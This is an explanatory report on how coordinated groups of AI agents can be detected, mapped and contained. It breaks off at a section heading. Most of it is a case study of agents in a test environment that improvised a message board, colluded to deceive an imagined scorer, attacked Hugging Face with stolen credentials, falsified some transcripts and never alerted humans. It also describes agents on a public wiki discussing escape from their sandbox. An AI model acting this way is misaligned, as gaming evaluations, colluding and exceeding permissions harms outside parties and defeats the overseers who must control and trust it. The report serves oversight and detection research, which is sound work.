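# Detecting, mapping and containing coordinated groups of AI agents whose structure is unknown

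## What is a coordinated population of AI agents, and what can be unknown about it?

An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as opening a file, running a program, reading the result and choosing the next step. Because the model is software, an operator can start a hundredth copy as easily as the first and run them all at once. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a software project that uses many agents. Some look for faults and report them, others write repairs, and others review the repairs and decide which ones enter the product. A manager agent directs the work by assigning tasks on a shared board.

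These agents form a population, meaning all the agents that could affect one another in a given setting, whether or not they do. Coordination is narrower and means that agents adjust their actions to one another, with good or bad results. A repair agent that picks up a fault report is coordinating with the agent that filed it. Collusion is coordination that serves the agents' own ends against the rules or interests of those they act for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, defines collusion more broadly as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It notes that older definitions usually include secrecy, which is a poor test for AI agents. For example, in the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another organised themselves, and some 700 of them attacked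 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They arranged this in messages that investigators could later read.

Journalists often call a coordinated group of AI agents a swarm. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* applies the word to any group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm more narrowly, as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

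### Four ways of acting together

The simplest way for agents to act in concert is for one of them, the coordinator, to hold the plan and assign work to the others, as the manager does in the software project.

Agents can also message their peers with nobody in charge. Two agents planning a trip might divide the work in one exchange, with one announcing that it will book the flights and the other taking the hotel. Hammond and colleagues point out that a single announcement is enough when all the agents want the same outcome, because the speaker has no reason to lie and the others have no reason not to go along with it.

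Agents can also coordinate by a third route, without sending messages. One agent leaves a trace in a shared medium, a place that several agents can read and write, and another agent finds the trace and acts on it. Biologists studying how termites build nests named this stigmergy. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), following the theorist Francis Heylighen, describes its four parts: an agent that acts, a medium that keeps traces, the trace itself, and a rule that connects a trace to later action. Suitable media are common in office and software work, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues.

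*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would coordinate through traces when nobody had told them that other agents existed. In each run, four agents shared one store, which the instructions described to each agent as its own scratch space. Two of the agents each held half of an arithmetic problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 659838 (39), the second had to add up the digits of 861298 (34), and both had to report the product, 1,326. Neither had the other's number. The other two agents had small problems of their own. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents in the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol. When the researchers gave each agent a private store and left the instructions unchanged,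 the pair succeeded in 0 of 50 runs in both versions of the experiment.

Whether this happened depended on small details. When the researchers removed the phrase "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. All the agents had looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but without the reminder none of the paired agents looked at the list again after its partner had written something. An operator can therefore cause agents to coordinate, without intending to, by including an ordinary reminder like this one. Models also differed, mainly in whether they wrote anything down. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash never stored its half of the sum in 100 runs of the original version, yet it found and used the missing half in every run in which the researchers had placed it in the store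 beforehand.

The fourth way involves no contact between agents, which behave alike because they share a common cause: the same model, the same prompt, the same task or the same outside event. If fifty agents with identical instructions to watch a company's share price all query the same website within a second of an announcement, none has influenced another, so this is not strictly coordination. It belongs with the other three ways because an observer who sees only the queries would see much the same thing if a coordinator had ordered them. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can become correlated only if information reaches both, but that information may come from a common source without passing between them.

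In the run of the store experiment described above, the two agents with separate problems both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", because each had to find the eighth term of a sequence. The second answer overwrote the first. One agent then read back what it took to be its own result, found the other's number, judged it wrong and submitted its own. A program that counts how often one agent reads another's entry records this as contact. In the rebuilt version with different wording, agents running GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, read one another's entries in 17 of 50 runs, although no agent had ever asked for a list of what the store held. Most of those reads happened because agents had independently chosen the same labels, such as "calc" and "temp". A stricter count, which ignored names that the reader had itself used, left 2 of the 17 runs. No run produced a correct joint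 answer.

Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, met the same difficulty outside the laboratory. Between May and July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages into a public German-language wiki for software developers, and many began putting the same kind of marker on their reports. Among newcomers whose first page lacked the marker, 40.2% of those that later adopted it had earlier requested other pages that carried it, compared with 31.7% of those that never adopted it. Lütje first took this gap as evidence that agents picked up the habit by reading, then withdrew the claim, because agents with similar dispositions might both visit such pages and write such markers. Agents built on one model may also favour the same choices. Researchers have statistical tests for this problem, including one that Riedl (2025) devised in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language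 Models* to distinguish a mere collection of agents from an integrated group. The private store gives stronger evidence, because it closes the channel and leaves every common cause in place, so whatever disappears must have depended on the channel. An observer with only a record of past events cannot make that change.

Real groups mix these routes. In July 2026, some agents gave orders and others bargained as equals, and nearly all of this communication passed through a shared board. Schroeder and colleagues expect influence campaigns to blur the categories further, with agents that adapt locally and report to a central node only occasionally.

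### What an observer may not know

The first unknown is which agents belong to the population, and even counting them can be hard. The wiki's published revision history contained 3,103 user names. The server's request log, which the wiki's operator released, contained 7,254, of which 2,578 had neither saved a page nor opened one for editing. User names are a poor measure of the number of agents when an agent can choose a new name at will. Lütje used a date marker in the agents' tasks to estimate that about 876 episodes of the evaluation produced the activity, and other methods gave estimates from 800 to 1,400. Copying also makes agents hard to count, because a developer can duplicate an agent or alter it slightly at almost no cost, and no agreed rule determines when the result counts as a new agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid,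 2026) calls this problem identity fluidity.

An observer may know which agents are members without knowing the links between them, the channels by which one agent can influence another. The wiki's log shows that somebody requested the first page used for coordination 17 seconds after it was created, but not whether the page arrived or changed what its reader did.

Roles are even harder to identify from a record. METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI let examine its records of the July incident, describes an example in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators thought a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of some project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, and that the agent that usually went by it was one of the main coordinators.

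A group's aim may be unclear even when its actions are visible. METR concluded from the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face that they mostly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would mark their own tests. Someone watching the attack could have supposed that they wanted the data they were taking.

All of this can also change during observation, so a map of such a group needs to be dated. The coordinator just mentioned issued about 20% of all assignments at first and about 5% two days later, as other coordinators became more active. A large share of the agents then stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why.

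### Who sees what

A developer that runs the agents has the best view, since it can keep their messages, their actions and often the written reasoning that precedes an action. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning. It still missed a small part of the communication, some of which took place on other boards, and about 7% of the transcripts contained passages that the agents had falsified. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to hand much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Even with full logs, investigators still have to find what matters in them and judge how far to trust them.

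The operator of a social network or wiki can see posts, account names, times and perhaps who viewed what. It cannot see agents' instructions or reasoning, and it usually cannot tell which accounts run on the same model. Schroeder and colleagues explain that platforms mostly look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. This method misses agents that vary their style and timing, and it can wrongly flag real people who suddenly rally to a cause as a coordinated campaign.

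Those attacked by a group of agents see only the effects, which reveal a good deal about what the group can do but very little about how it is organised. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published days after the attack, draws on more than 17,000 recorded events. From these the company could rebuild the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. It recognised that automated agents were responsible but did not know which model they ran on. It described a single "autonomous agent framework", whereas METR, which had access to the messages, later found some 700 agents with shifting leaders.

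### Describing the pattern of links

Network science has terms for describing that organisation. For example, suppose six agents, A to F, work on one project. E decides what needs doing and tells D. D passes the instructions to A, and A divides them between B and C. F exchanges nothing with the others. This network has four links: E to D, D to A, A to B, and A to C. They are called directed links because influence runs one way along each. The whole pattern is the network's topology.

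An agent's degree is the number of links it has. A has three links and D has two. B, C and E have one each, and F has none. A hub is a member with far more links than most, so the only candidate in this small network is A. But the coordinator is E, so an investigator who looked for the coordinator by counting links would wrongly pick A.

Centrality measures, such as degree, rate how important a member's position is, and different measures give different answers. Betweenness, in its simplest form, counts the pairs of other agents whose shortest connection runs through an agent. If we ignore direction, A scores five, D scores three and the others score zero. Counting how many agents each one's instructions can eventually reach reverses the order, with E reaching four, D three and A two.

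A to E also form a connected part of the network, since a path of links joins any two of them, while F is not connected to any other member. Network scientists call a connected part a giant component when it contains a sizeable share of the network's members. Information or instructions then have a route through much of the population, although one-way links may limit where they can start.

A shared medium can add many links at once. If all six agents could read and write one file, each could influence the five others, which makes 30 directed links. With 1,200 agents, there would be 1,438,800. Agents will use only a fraction of these links, and finding out which ones requires a record of who read what.

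A group of any size is decentralised if it can keep working without any one of its agents. Six agents that each take the next job from a common list are decentralised, because the other five carry on when one stops, while a thousand agents that wait for orders from a single coordinator are centralised. In an interview with CBS News, the AI safety researcher Krueger compares swarms to a bee colony, which can divide up its work without direction from the queen. A decentralised group may still depend on something that isn't an agent. The four agents in the store experiment had no leader, but their joint success vanished when they lost the shared store.

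### Wanted and unwanted coordination

Operators often deploy agents in groups because they want them to coordinate. CBS News gives the example of a hospital whose agents retrieve patient records and arrange admissions together. Too little coordination can also cause harm. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. In their set-up, the two sets of rules required drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The two models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

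An observer cannot tell from a group's topology which kind of coordination they have found. The six-agent network above could describe a hospital's admissions desk or an attack. Checking for messages does not settle it either, since pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging any. The difference is whether the people the agents act for allowed the channel and would accept the aim. A monitor (a person, program or model that watches agents and raises alarms) therefore needs information about what the operator authorised as well as what the agents did. Idowu and colleagues add that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable coordination shifts with context and that current detection methods handle it poorly. They also warn that heavily penalising every form of coordination would make agents too cautious to cooperate where cooperation is useful.

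## How did about 1,200 isolated OpenAI agents come to work together in July 2026?

OpenAI calls the July 2026 incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. METR and OpenAI each published an account of it on 26 August 2026. For METR's account, two of its staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, mostly studying what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also covers the preceding months and the company's response.

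### Notes in a shared repository

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate each run from the internet and from other runs. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from Artifactory, an internal repository. Many agents used the same login credentials, and Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, so OpenAI had unintentionally given the isolated agents a shared medium.

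On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not access. While trying to reach them, it happened to leave a file in Artifactory. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, other agents came across similar notes and began adding their own. The credentials OpenAI had issued already allowed them to do this.

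When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found the same sequence elsewhere. An agent would write something into shared infrastructure, often as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent would find it, infer that it was not alone and start collaborating there. This is stigmergy, as in the store experiment, but here some agents later addressed one another directly. OpenAI dates the first confirmed two-way exchange on a second copy of Artifactory to 17 June.

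### The message board of 8 July

OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July after an outage, which erased the existing messages, and resumed its security tests the next day. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Within a day some of them were posting messages in Artifactory again.

At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent unaware of those messages started the board that most of the group would use. Seven hours earlier, it had found that it could create folders in a part of the repository visible to other agents. At first it only explored whether this could help it cheat. After concluding that its task was impossible, it wrote a request for ideas as a folder name, and agents that saw the request replied in the same way. The agent reasoned that many others had discovered messaging on their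 own at the same time, but METR thinks the agent's request had inspired them.

Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Part of this growth came from further batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Most agents never joined. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% took part.

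Questions and requests were very common on the first evening. Over the whole period, METR classified 37,386 messages as sharing information or ideas, 19,261 as questions or requests and 6,716 as results.

### Why the agents joined

In each ExploitGym task, the agent must use a given flaw to break into a program, but some of the flaws can't be used that way. The benchmark's creators estimate that this affects 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI counted 198 of 898 tasks (22%) that no model had solved in any of its tests. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also joined more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, since they had longer to explore their surroundings.

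Impossible tasks gave individual agents a reason to look for help, but METR thinks hundreds of agents with different tasks worked on the same projects because of a mistaken belief about the scorer. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without breaking into the program. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting their answers. Instead, they worked together to deceive the scorer they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

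The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to find the solutions. METR had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to separate. The labels are good evidence that both motives were common, but weaker evidence that the scorer mattered more.

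The agents also seemed disposed to help one another. The labelling found this motive in only 21 of the 100 cases, but it is clearer from what the agents did. The founder passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and could run for longer because its budget was much larger. Others volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. One agent agreed to try something that might crash its environment, announced the test and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes the others grew worried, then posted warnings not to repeat the test. METR found no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

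It is harder to say how far this was altruism. Several volunteers thought they had little to lose, because the forbidden answer already appeared in their records and they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Others gave in to pressure. One agent tried to delay, but went ahead when a peer told it that its own score was already worthless and that the result would "save hundreds". The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it decided that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

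Training probably contributed. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company sells. OpenAI teaches its models to communicate through an official tool. It found that in rare cases agents had also learned to improvise channels when that tool was switched off, and that training had then rewarded this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. This part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own account, because METR's terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

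The agents may also have communicated more easily because they shared a model. The founder's first message was so short that an outsider could hardly have understood it. METR often saw agents understand such messages immediately, and suggests that copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks need less explanation.

### The rules they made

Agents chose their own names, often based on their task number. METR at first doubted that a name always referred to the same agent, but after tracing messages to their writers, concluded that names usually did. At least 24,778 messages used a fixed reply format that named a sender or recipient, and METR suspects that the true number of targeted messages is much higher. Each message could hold only a little text, so agents split files into pieces and posted them separately. METR identified 5,161 files sent between 7 and 13 July, spread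 over almost a million entries.

As the main list became crowded, agents began setting up mailboxes, which were folders where others could leave them messages. An agent announced the first clear example on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent, annoyed by the clutter, had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, in the earliest clear case of copying, an agent inspected a third mailbox seven minutes after it was created and decided to follow the pattern. Its own mailbox eventually collected 124 entries. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes.

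The agents also had rules for shared work. An agent could own a file or a project, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. There were 3,810 messages of this broad type, which also included plans and assignments. A few coordinators assigned work to many others, but only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's motive sample joined the attack because of an assignment or an agreed division of labour.

Sometimes the rules worked well. On one team, a file disappeared while the agent that owned it was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up what the group had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when no one vetoed this. The owner later thanked it. Another time, an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real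 person, and the first complied.

In other cases the rules gave no protection. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none arrived. Another asked everyone to wait but found that somebody had overwritten a shared repository anyway. The board could not enforce a hold, so an agent that missed or ignored the request could carry on.

Names could also be misused, since anyone could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages. To do this, an agent published one key and kept a matching key secret. Others could use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key had written a message. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature proved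 only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name with that key. METR also found one agent that apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

METR concludes that the group reached some milestones that a single agent could not have reached, because some experiments needed one agent to risk its run while others watched. But by 13 July the agents had found no general way to deceive the scorer they imagined. METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

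### From the board to the attack

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' working login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it obtained internal data from the company's servers, and another agent confirmed the result. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20%. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined it. That figure covers agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

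Agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task, but most did not hold back. METR describes one exception that refused to take part and another that kept using stolen credentials but stopped short of deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Another agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Other agents' involvement had become a reason to take part, so each agent that joined could make it easier for the next to do the same.

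### Why nobody saw the whole

People at OpenAI had seen agents using Artifactory as a message board at least twice before the July group formed. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent taking part in message board activity and also observed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

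The third sign came on 5 July, after heavy traffic from agents had made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the repository. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and removed the shared credentials from new runs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or recognize the significance of the communication. Responders treated the incident as a server compromise, and the tests resumed two days later.

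The shared credentials had made the pattern harder to see, because a login used by many agents cannot alone show which of them wrote a note or whether two notes came from the same agent. Removing the credentials did not prevent a new board, because agents could post to it with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. The company used AI models to monitor the written reasoning of some agents, but had concentrated on the agents its staff used for programming rather than on training and test runs.

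METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found none in which an agent tried to alert a human, though agents considered it in three to six cases. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few instead reported problems to the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

OpenAI still did not make the connection to its own agents after Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. A separate alert on 19 July led responders to files that the agents had stored with an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had identified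 the message board by 27 June, so the main failure before July was in passing on and interpreting what they had found.

### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the terms of METR's work. They limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the notes from May and further break-ins at OpenAI up to 19 July. They also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report and allowed METR to quote no more than thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it received free access to OpenAI's models, used about $400,000 worth of it, and relied on the models for much of the reading. It also acknowledges that, in making judgement calls, it considered the risk of discouraging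 companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

On its first two visits, METR relied on about 285 transcripts, many of them chosen because they contained signs of intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost every transcript that mentioned the board, and METR then traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents responsible. Many transcripts still lacked short stretches, often where an agent's environment had reset, and METR estimates that the final set covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. METR also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, usually to within a minute, though a few were off by hours.

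The two accounts do not independently confirm each other. OpenAI based its report partly on METR's findings, and METR did not see the report before publication and was not tasked with checking it.

### The German wiki

METR's terms also excluded the question of whether the July events were part of a wider pattern, although several OpenAI researchers told its investigators that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. The German programming wiki that Lütje analysed offers some outside evidence. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the researchers Von Arx, Kitts, Larsen and Byrd found the agents' posts there and pieced them together. The technology news site tbreak explains that their report counts roughly 18,000 posts, while Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits.

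The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May, the same week that notes began to accumulate in Artifactory. Willison, a software developer who summarised the report, gives the later dates. On 24 May the agents began posting collections of links, which a human moderator removed on 2 June. From 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week, and on 22 June their activity fell to zero, presumably because OpenAI had stopped them. A last burst of activity followed on 1 and 2 July. Besides sharing test answers, the agents discussed ways around their restrictions.

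The posts are well documented, but there is less public evidence about who ran the agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them as "believed to be OpenAI's". Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks without disclosing it. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think this was a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents had permission to access the web and did not need to escape a sandbox. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's agents improvised shared message boards both inside a closed test environment and on the open internet.

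## Can coordination be detected from behaviour alone?

Investigators could reconstruct the July group because OpenAI had kept the agents' messages. Outside observers usually have only a record of which account did what, to which target, and when. Researchers who look for influence campaigns on social media work from similar records, so their method is the obvious one to try on AI agents.

The older approach checks accounts one by one for signs of automation. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of methods for detecting online deception, explains that this approach is weak because an account can look ordinary by itself and reveal its role in a group only when compared with other accounts. Checking for automation also helps little when every account is run by an AI agent.

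### Building a co-action network

The observer first chooses a trace, a feature of behaviour that coordinated accounts might have in common, such as when they act, what text or links they post, or which targets they pick. If the trace is re-shared posts, the observer lists the accounts on one side and the posts on the other, and connects each account to every post it re-shared.

Each pair of accounts then gets a similarity score. A common choice, cosine similarity, divides the number of posts that both accounts re-shared by the square root of the product of their two totals. If one account re-shared 4 posts, the other re-shared 9, and 3 posts were on both lists, the score is 3 divided by the square root of 36, or 0.5. Scores range from 0 for accounts with no posts in common to 1 for accounts with identical lists. Researchers often give popular posts less weight, because thousands of unconnected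 people may re-share a famous singer's announcement, while few will come across the same obscure post.

To interpret a similarity score, an observer needs to know how similar two independent accounts would be. A null model estimates this by describing how the accounts would behave if none coordinated. For example, suppose two agents each query a website in 10 of the 1,000 minutes on record, and 3 of those minutes are the same for both. If each agent chose its minutes independently and at random, about 1 in 12,000 such pairs would share three or more.

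The observer keeps the pairs whose similarity is very improbable under the null model. Larger populations need a stricter threshold because they contain more pairs. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, so a 1-in-12,000 coincidence would occur more than 4,000 times by chance, and the threshold has to be far stricter than 1 in 12,000.

Finally, the observer looks for dense groups among the remaining pairs. Pairs that match by chance tend to be scattered across the population, whereas members of a coordinated team will mostly resemble one another. If 40 of the 45 possible pairs among ten agents pass the threshold, chance is a poor explanation.

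The result is a co-action network, which *Beyond Disinformation* calls a latent coordination network. A connection in it means that two agents behaved alike, whether or not any channel exists between them, so it is not a link in the sense used so far. The connections also have no direction, so finding out who influenced whom requires other methods.

### What would independent agents have done?

The whole procedure depends on the null model. In the example above, suppose the website publishes new figures during only 100 of the 1,000 minutes, and both agents query it only then. If agents chose at random within those 100 minutes, about 6% of pairs would have three or more coincidences, so the same behaviour is now unremarkable. The first null model left out the website's timetable, which is a common cause of both agents' query times.

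Rival shops may raise their prices at the same time only because their costs rose. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) treats distinguishing intended coordination from unplanned collective behaviour as essential to understanding how influence spreads online.

An analyst can easily get the null model wrong, as happened in one analysis of the German wiki. For the preprint *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) took pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours and counted how many came from two different agents. He then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times, recounting each time. His first result looked like strong evidence of coordination, with a probability of about 1 in 2,000 under the null model. But his program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent. All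 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, no shuffle could produce a higher count, and the test would have given the same result whatever the agents had done. He noticed the mistake only because the number of pairs from different agents was identical to the total number of pairs.

The corrected test gave the opposite result. Among agents with at least five edits, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (89%) came from different agents, significantly fewer than in the shuffles. The agents had mostly been returning to pages they were already working on. But they were also passing information to one another. Murtuza found that 4,320 of 13,692 edits (32%) contained language typical of messages, such as "relay", urgent requests or a sign-off with the agent's name. An observer who had only the times and pages would have missed this. Murtuza warns that this kind of test has little power to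 detect moderate coordination among 606 agents.

Popular targets also distort the count. Murtuza had excluded eight general pages, including the wiki's front page, that almost every visiting agent edited. When he put them back, the number of pairs rose from 27,162 to 556,513, and most of the "co-action" then came from agents visiting the same few obvious pages.

AI agents make the common-cause problem worse. According to *Beyond Disinformation*, the standard method assumes that legitimate users are to some degree unique. People differ in their interests, habits and working hours, but copies of one model with the same instructions lack most of these differences. A null model based on human users would therefore flag such copies as coordinated even if they had never been in contact.

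A developer that wants to know whether its agents influence one another can instead build the null model from isolated copies. It runs copies of the same model with the same prompt, settings, tools and tasks, but gives each its own environment so that they can't leave anything for one another. It exposes them all to the same outside events and scores every pair as before. Any similarity between the isolated copies comes from common causes, so only similarity beyond that level among the original agents suggests coordination.

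The private store in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues is a small version of this comparison, and it shows that the choice of trace matters too. The paired GPT-6 Astra agents wrote to the store in all 50 runs whether it was shared or private. They used it more when it was private (6.2 operations per agent against 5.0, and 8.5 against 5.3 in the rebuilt version) because they kept checking for a number that never arrived. An observer who measured how much agents used the store would have suspected the isolated ones. Correct joint answers revealed the coordination, but an observer can recognise those only by knowing what information each agent started with.

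The isolated copies must also match the real agents closely. In the same research, one GPT-5.4 mini agent read another's entry in 22 of 30 runs with the model's reasoning effort set to "none" and in 7 of 28 with it set to "low". The researchers had to discard many runs in both conditions, so the setting may not explain the whole difference, but a baseline run at the wrong setting could still mislead. A platform rarely knows the model or the prompt, so it can only guess at a suitable baseline.

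A platform that wants to find accounts with a hidden common operator may also need a different baseline. If one operator tells a thousand agents to praise the same candidate at nine o'clock, isolated copies with those instructions would do it too, and comparing the agents with these copies would not reveal the campaign. The platform needs to detect the shared prompt, so its null model should describe unconnected users.

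### Shared goals and varied words

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much similarity comes from a shared goal and how much from knowing one's teammates. The simulated social network had 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Ten ran a campaign to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 acted as ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts.

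In the first setting, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review their results and suggest tactics. A separate agent combined these suggestions into a ranked list for all of them. The researchers ran each setting three times for 50 rounds.

| Average measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary users |
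|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the text of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Similarity of the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Share of possible directed ties within the team that agents used | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |

Telling the agents their teammates' names produced most of the change in behaviour that a joint strategy did, even though nobody had told them how to cooperate. But most of the gap between campaign agents and ordinary users was already there when the agents knew only their goal. For re-shared posts, the gap was 0.17 at that stage and 0.24 at the end. Similarity among agents would therefore help a platform looking for a common operator, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents are adjusting to one another.

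The simulation does not show how much of the early similarity was independent, because the ten agents could see and re-share one another's posts even in the first setting. The researchers also did not test a detector. They already knew which ten agents to average, whereas a platform would have to find them first. They used one model, three runs per setting and a team of only ten, so the size of these effects elsewhere is uncertain.

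The ordinary users ran on the same model as the campaign agents but wrote far less uniformly, presumably because each had its own profile and no campaign to promote. An operator could try to make the campaign agents' writing less uniform too by giving each one a different character.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes four accounts that appear to have been coordinated on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those Li had collected at that point, almost all on one day. The coordination was easier to detect from their timing than from their wording. Comments by the same account were more varied than normal, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258 for other accounts, so a search for repeated text would have made the four look less suspicious than the rest. But on the 877 posts where more than one of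 them commented, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

Li takes this as direct evidence of coordination and thinks one person ran all four accounts, though he accepts that the varied text could mean there were several operators. The four accounts commented on new posts within about 12 minutes on average, compared with a usual delay of 2.4 hours, but separate programs monitoring the same feed of new posts could also comment close together.

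Comparing the meaning of posts instead of their exact words might reveal some of the coordination that varied wording hides. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulation of the messaging service Telegram for testing detectors, treats how much as an open question. It also cites an earlier simulation, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data became less accurate when language models ran the fake accounts. People also struggle to recognise AI-written text. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which their accuracy was 50 to 52%, barely better than chance. In its own simulations, adding 80 AI agents that argued against a position raised the share of opponents by 12.5% in a debate on abortion and by 33.2% in one on capitalism. Individual messages looked natural, and the influence was visible only in the overall shift of opinion, which doesn't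 show a platform which accounts caused it.

### What regular timing reveals

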